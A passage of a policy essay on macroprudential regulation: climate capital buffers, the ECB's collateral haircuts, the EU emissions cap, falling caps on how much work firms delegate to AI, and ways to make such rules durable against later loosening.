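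A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, including €10 billion of loans to coal and oil companies, would need €200 million of capital to meet either a 0.2% general buffer or a 2% sectoral buffer on those loans. If it replaced €1 billion of the coal and oil loans with loans to other firms that had the same risk weight, its sectoral requirement would fall by €20 million and its general requirement would stay the same.

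In an illustrative calculation, a buffer against transition risk raises the total capital requirement for large euro area banks by 0.59 percentage points. Estimates from earlier studies imply that this would reduce annual credit growth by between almost zero and about 6 percentage points. According to the report, the reduction would probably be toward the low end if authorities act in calm times, which is another argument for starting early.

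Authorities could also set a threshold for concentration, above which a bank faces closer supervision or a surcharge. The report simulated a threshold that a quarter of banks exceed. If those banks reduced their concentration to the threshold, their climate-related losses would fall by 7.4–9.1%. A threshold defined this way falls as banks diversify, so the report recommends basing later thresholds on absolute risk. A threshold for AI use set the same way would probably rise with average use.

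The ESRB's *Review of the EU Macroprudential Framework for the Banking Sector* (2022) suggested adapting the large-exposure limit or creating a new limit on climate concentration. Either could slow the build-up of risk without requiring more capital.

### Objections, and what authorities have adopted

Banks oppose the climate buffer. In its response to a consultation on the buffer, the European Banking Federation argues that deep uncertainty and long time horizons don't fit the buffer's design (EBF, 2026). It also warns that banks might have to hold capital twice for the same risk, and that the buffer could penalise the industries and regions most in need of investment.

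A bank doesn't need capital today for a flood in 2060, because authorities can raise the requirement as the danger gets closer. The ESRB report describes scenarios of one to five years as the most relevant for setting a buffer. Waiting works less well for human skills. Banks usually get up to a year to meet a higher countercyclical capital buffer, but training a specialist can take a decade, so a regulator who waits until the danger is close may be too late.

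Other critics want measures beyond a buffer. Sustainable Finance Lab's *A macroprudential approach to European bank resilience* argues that supervisors tend to set buffers too low to be effective. It explores limits on the emissions each bank finances, starting from a baseline and extending to 2050, but acknowledges that these could stretch central banks' mandates.

EU law now explicitly allows authorities to use the systemic risk buffer against climate risk, but the detailed guidelines, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) wrote in 2020 without climate risk in mind, have been an obstacle. An authority that follows them has to target all manufacturing, including industries that climate policy hardly affects (EBA 2026). The EBA's proposed changes would allow a buffer on oil refining alone, for example, or on loans in particular flood-prone municipalities. In its April slides, *CP on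 amending the SyRB Guidelines* (2026), the EBA moved the planned completion from mid-year to the third or fourth quarter. The changes would apply six months after publication.

In September 2026, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, suggested a buffer that would apply when a bank's lending to high-emitting sectors passes a threshold. De Meulemeester (2026), in *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks*, reported that no authority had yet introduced a blanket climate buffer. In July, the campaign group Finance Watch had proposed one that would require about €18 billion of extra capital across the EU, according to MLex's *Climate systemic risk requires specific bank capital buffer, advocacy group says* (2026).

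The ECB has adopted a narrower measure to protect itself and the euro area's national central banks. Banks pledge assets as collateral when they borrow from these central banks. Since 15 June 2026, the central banks have reduced the value they give to some corporate bonds pledged this way, depending on how sensitive the bonds are to the shift away from fossil fuels. The Brussels Times' *ECB tightens collateral rules to shield against climate-linked economic shocks* reports that they will extend this to company loans no earlier than the end of 2027, with a maximum reduction of 5%. They will update the reductions every year using the latest climate data, so the rule can tighten without a new law.

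Authorities move faster when the risk is more familiar. Austria's regulator introduced a buffer on certain commercial property loans only in 2025. It set the buffer at 1% because new EU rules might change the risk weights on these loans. After data showed that the rules had made little difference, it proposed raising the buffer to 3.5%, and the EBA did not object (EBA, 2026).

Austria's experience supports starting with a small requirement and increasing it as evidence arrives. The climate buffer shows how slow authorities can be to introduce any requirement when they have no past losses to cite. They would have the same excuse for delay if dependence on AI grew gradually.

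### A cap that falls every year

The EU's emissions trading system tightens on a schedule set in law. Power stations, factories and airlines must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU issues fewer allowances every year. A 2023 revision set the annual cut at 4.3% of a fixed historical amount from 2024 to 2027, and 4.4% from 2028.

The cap falls much faster when each year's cut is a percentage of a fixed historical amount rather than of the previous year's cap. If the historical amount is 100 and the cap is now 60, cutting the cap by 4.4% of the historical amount each year brings it to zero in 14 years. Cutting it by 4.4% of the previous year's cap would leave it at 32 after the same period.

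The EU's original schedule for emissions allowances did not account for the recession after 2008. Emissions fell faster than the cap, companies accumulated about two billion spare allowances, and the price fell below €5 in 2013. The EU later added a trigger to correct the schedule. Since 2019, it has held back some of the allowances it would have auctioned whenever the surplus exceeds a set level.

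By 2024, emissions covered by the system were about half their 2005 level, although subsidies for renewable energy also helped. The EU could write this schedule because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same amount every year and companies can calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn, whereas a limit on AI delegation has no unit as stable.

### Tightening a limit as AI improves

A fixed limit on delegation can become too loose as AI improves. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with Δ = 2, a 30% cap lets a less skilled person overtake an AI with a skill of 0.5, but not one with a skill above 0.54.

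A regulator could respond with a cap that falls over time. In the next table, which is calculated from the model's equations, the regulator expects AI skill to rise from 0.5 by 0.05 a year. The table compares the scheduled cap with the cap needed if AI instead improves 50% faster or stops improving after two years. Each cap has to be slightly below the number given.

| Year | Scheduled cap (%) | Cap needed if AI improves 50% faster (%) | Cap needed if AI stops improving after year 2 (%) |
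|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25 | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | 18 | 11 | 25 |
| 6 | 11 | 3 | 25 |

If AI improves faster than expected, the schedule is too loose by year 2. If progress stops, firms have to give up useful delegation for no benefit. Tying the cap to measured AI skill avoids both problems but introduces a delay. In the faster case, a test in year 2 would give a cap of 21%, but if firms had a year to comply, AI would have improved enough by then to require a cap of 16%. The regulator would therefore still need a short-term forecast to set the cap for the AI skill it expected when the cap took effect.

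Such a rule would need at least four measurements: how well AI does the actual job, how well people do it unaided, how much of it firms delegate to AI, and how quickly people forget how to do it.

The speed of forgetting, Δ in the model, may be the most important parameter. With an AI skill of 0.8, the model's cap is 20% if Δ is 1 but only 6% if Δ is 4. Errors in measuring AI skill change the cap less. If Δ is 2 and the measured skill is off by 0.05 in either direction, the correct cap is between 8% and 14%. Nobody has measured Δ, so a regulator might learn more from studies of forgetting than from better tests of AI.

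A more basic objection to this schedule is that the cap falls toward zero as AI nears perfection, so people would have to give up AI almost entirely when it was most useful. Few industries would accept this, and most would be right to refuse.

The regulator could instead tighten the requirement for a reserve of skilled people. When AI did 30% of an industry's work, firms might have to rehearse an outage every year. At 60%, they might also have to keep a certified group in regular practice. The trigger would have to allow time for training. If delegation rises by 4 points a year and training takes three years, the rule has to trigger at 48% for people to be ready at 60%. If delegation speeds up to 12 points a year after the trigger, it will reach 84% by the time the trainees are ready. So the regulator should also watch for sudden acceleration, which a gap rule can detect.

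### Do permanent rules last?

A rule that is supposed to tighten for 20 years has to last through several governments. Jihad Dagher's *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), an IMF working paper, examined ten famous financial booms and busts since the 18th century. Governments repeatedly loosened regulation or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash, and the new rules did not always survive the next boom. Because Dagher chose famous crises, his cases can't show how often rules survive booms that end without a crisis.

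This pattern would be worse with AI. In finance, a crash eventually comes and voters remember why the rules existed. If dependence on AI grows without a crash, governments may weaken the rules in good times and never be prompted to restore them.

The Glass-Steagall rules show how slowly a strong law can erode. In 1933, the US Congress separated ordinary banking from most securities business. In 1987, the Federal Reserve began to allow some banking groups to own securities firms that earned up to 5% of their revenue from otherwise forbidden business. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. By the time Congress repealed the ban on such combinations in 1999, the exceptions had removed much of its effect. Economists still dispute whether the repeal contributed to the 2008 crisis, since Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were not part of deposit-taking groups.

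Regulators are now loosening the rules written after 2008 too. In November 2025, American regulators reduced the leverage requirement for the largest banking groups. They kept the 3% minimum but replaced the extra 2% with half of each group's international surcharge. JPMorgan's surcharge is 2.5%, so its total requirement falls from 5% to 4.25%, or $7.5 billion less capital for every $1 trillion of exposures. In March 2026, they also proposed easing other capital requirements.

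In December 2025, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the core capital that the banking system needs, from about 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. The UK also postponed the final Basel rules by a year, to January 2027. The EU has applied most of these rules since 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks to 2027. In July 2026, the ECB supported simplifying the rules provided that this did not make banks less resilient.

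Some of this loosening may be justified. American regulators argued that the old leverage rule discouraged banks from trading safe government bonds, and the Bank of England pointed to changes in the risks that banks take. Regulators also need to be able to relax mistaken rules. But officials can nearly always find a reasonable argument for one small reduction, and a series of small reductions can greatly weaken a rule, as happened with Glass-Steagall.

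### Making rules harder to weaken

Legislators can protect a rule by deciding who has to act, and how publicly, before anyone can weaken it.

| Device | What it takes to weaken the rule | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A new law | Glass-Steagall | Regulators widened the exceptions for 12 years before the repeal |
| Supermajority | Usually two-thirds of the legislature | Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing | Parliament loosened it in March 2025 |
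| Comply-or-explain duty | A public explanation by the authority | The credit-gap guide for the CCyB | European authorities largely stopped following it |
| Automatic tightening | A decision to stop the next step | US limits on Medicare payments to doctors | Congress blocked scheduled cuts 17 times, then abolished the formula |

A statute works best when it leaves little room for interpretation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars American regulators from setting the basic capital ratios of large banks below the general levels in force that year. But regulators could cut the extra leverage requirement in 2025 without Congress because they had created it themselves.

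Requiring a supermajority to change a rule gives it stronger protection, but not absolute protection. Germany's outgoing parliament loosened the borrowing limit after an election but before the new members took their seats, because parties opposed to the change would soon have had enough votes to block it. A supermajority requirement also makes a rule harder to correct if it turns out to be a mistake.

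A duty to explain imposes little burden and keeps decisions flexible. The ESRB's 2022 paper recommended greater transparency and common methods to reduce inaction bias, along with a clear allocation of responsibilities. These measures would make weak explanations easier to spot.

Officials with a bias toward inaction tend to leave a CCyB at zero, but the same bias would lead them to let an automatic increase go ahead. The EU's output floor tightens automatically. It began at 50% in 2025 and rises by 5 points a year until 2029, then reaches 72.5% in 2030, although banks get temporary relief for some loans.

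Automatic rules can still fail if each step hurts a well-organised group. Doctors could see the next Medicare cut coming and lobby against it every time. The emissions cap has held up better, perhaps because governments earn money from the allowances and companies that have invested in clean technology benefit from a high carbon price. An AI rule might last longer if it gave some groups a reason to defend it, such as colleges that train the reserve staff and firms that have already paid for them.

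A schedule can also be postponed before it starts. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties only days before they were due to take effect. Companies that had prepared early gained little from doing so, and others may now expect further delays. A small first step that takes effect soon may therefore protect a schedule better than an ambitious one several years away.

### The case against binding future governments

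Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should expire after 19 years so that no generation could govern the next. A supermajority rule on AI would let today's voters overrule a larger number of later voters, who would also know much more about AI. If AI became reliable and people had good ways of sharing in its benefits, a law requiring them to do routine work by hand would waste their time.

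A government can also bind its successors by doing nothing. If it lets the last school for a profession close, a later parliament can't restore the profession with a vote, whereas it could quickly repeal a training requirement. When a loss is irreversible, a rule that preserves a skill leaves later voters with more choices, even though they have to pay for it in the meantime.

This argument supports rules that keep an option open while imposing a moderate burden. It does not justify permanently banning a useful technology, which could deprive several generations of benefits they would never get back. Nor does it justify making a rule nearly impossible to repeal, because a later government would have to repeal the rule to use the option it preserved.

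Legislators could leave the final decision to an ordinary majority but make it slower and more public. A rule might continue or tighten by default, with an independent review every five years. Parliament could stop the next step by a simple vote, but the change would take effect a year later. During that year, firms would have to keep their trained staff, and the reviewers could publish how well those staff still work without AI.
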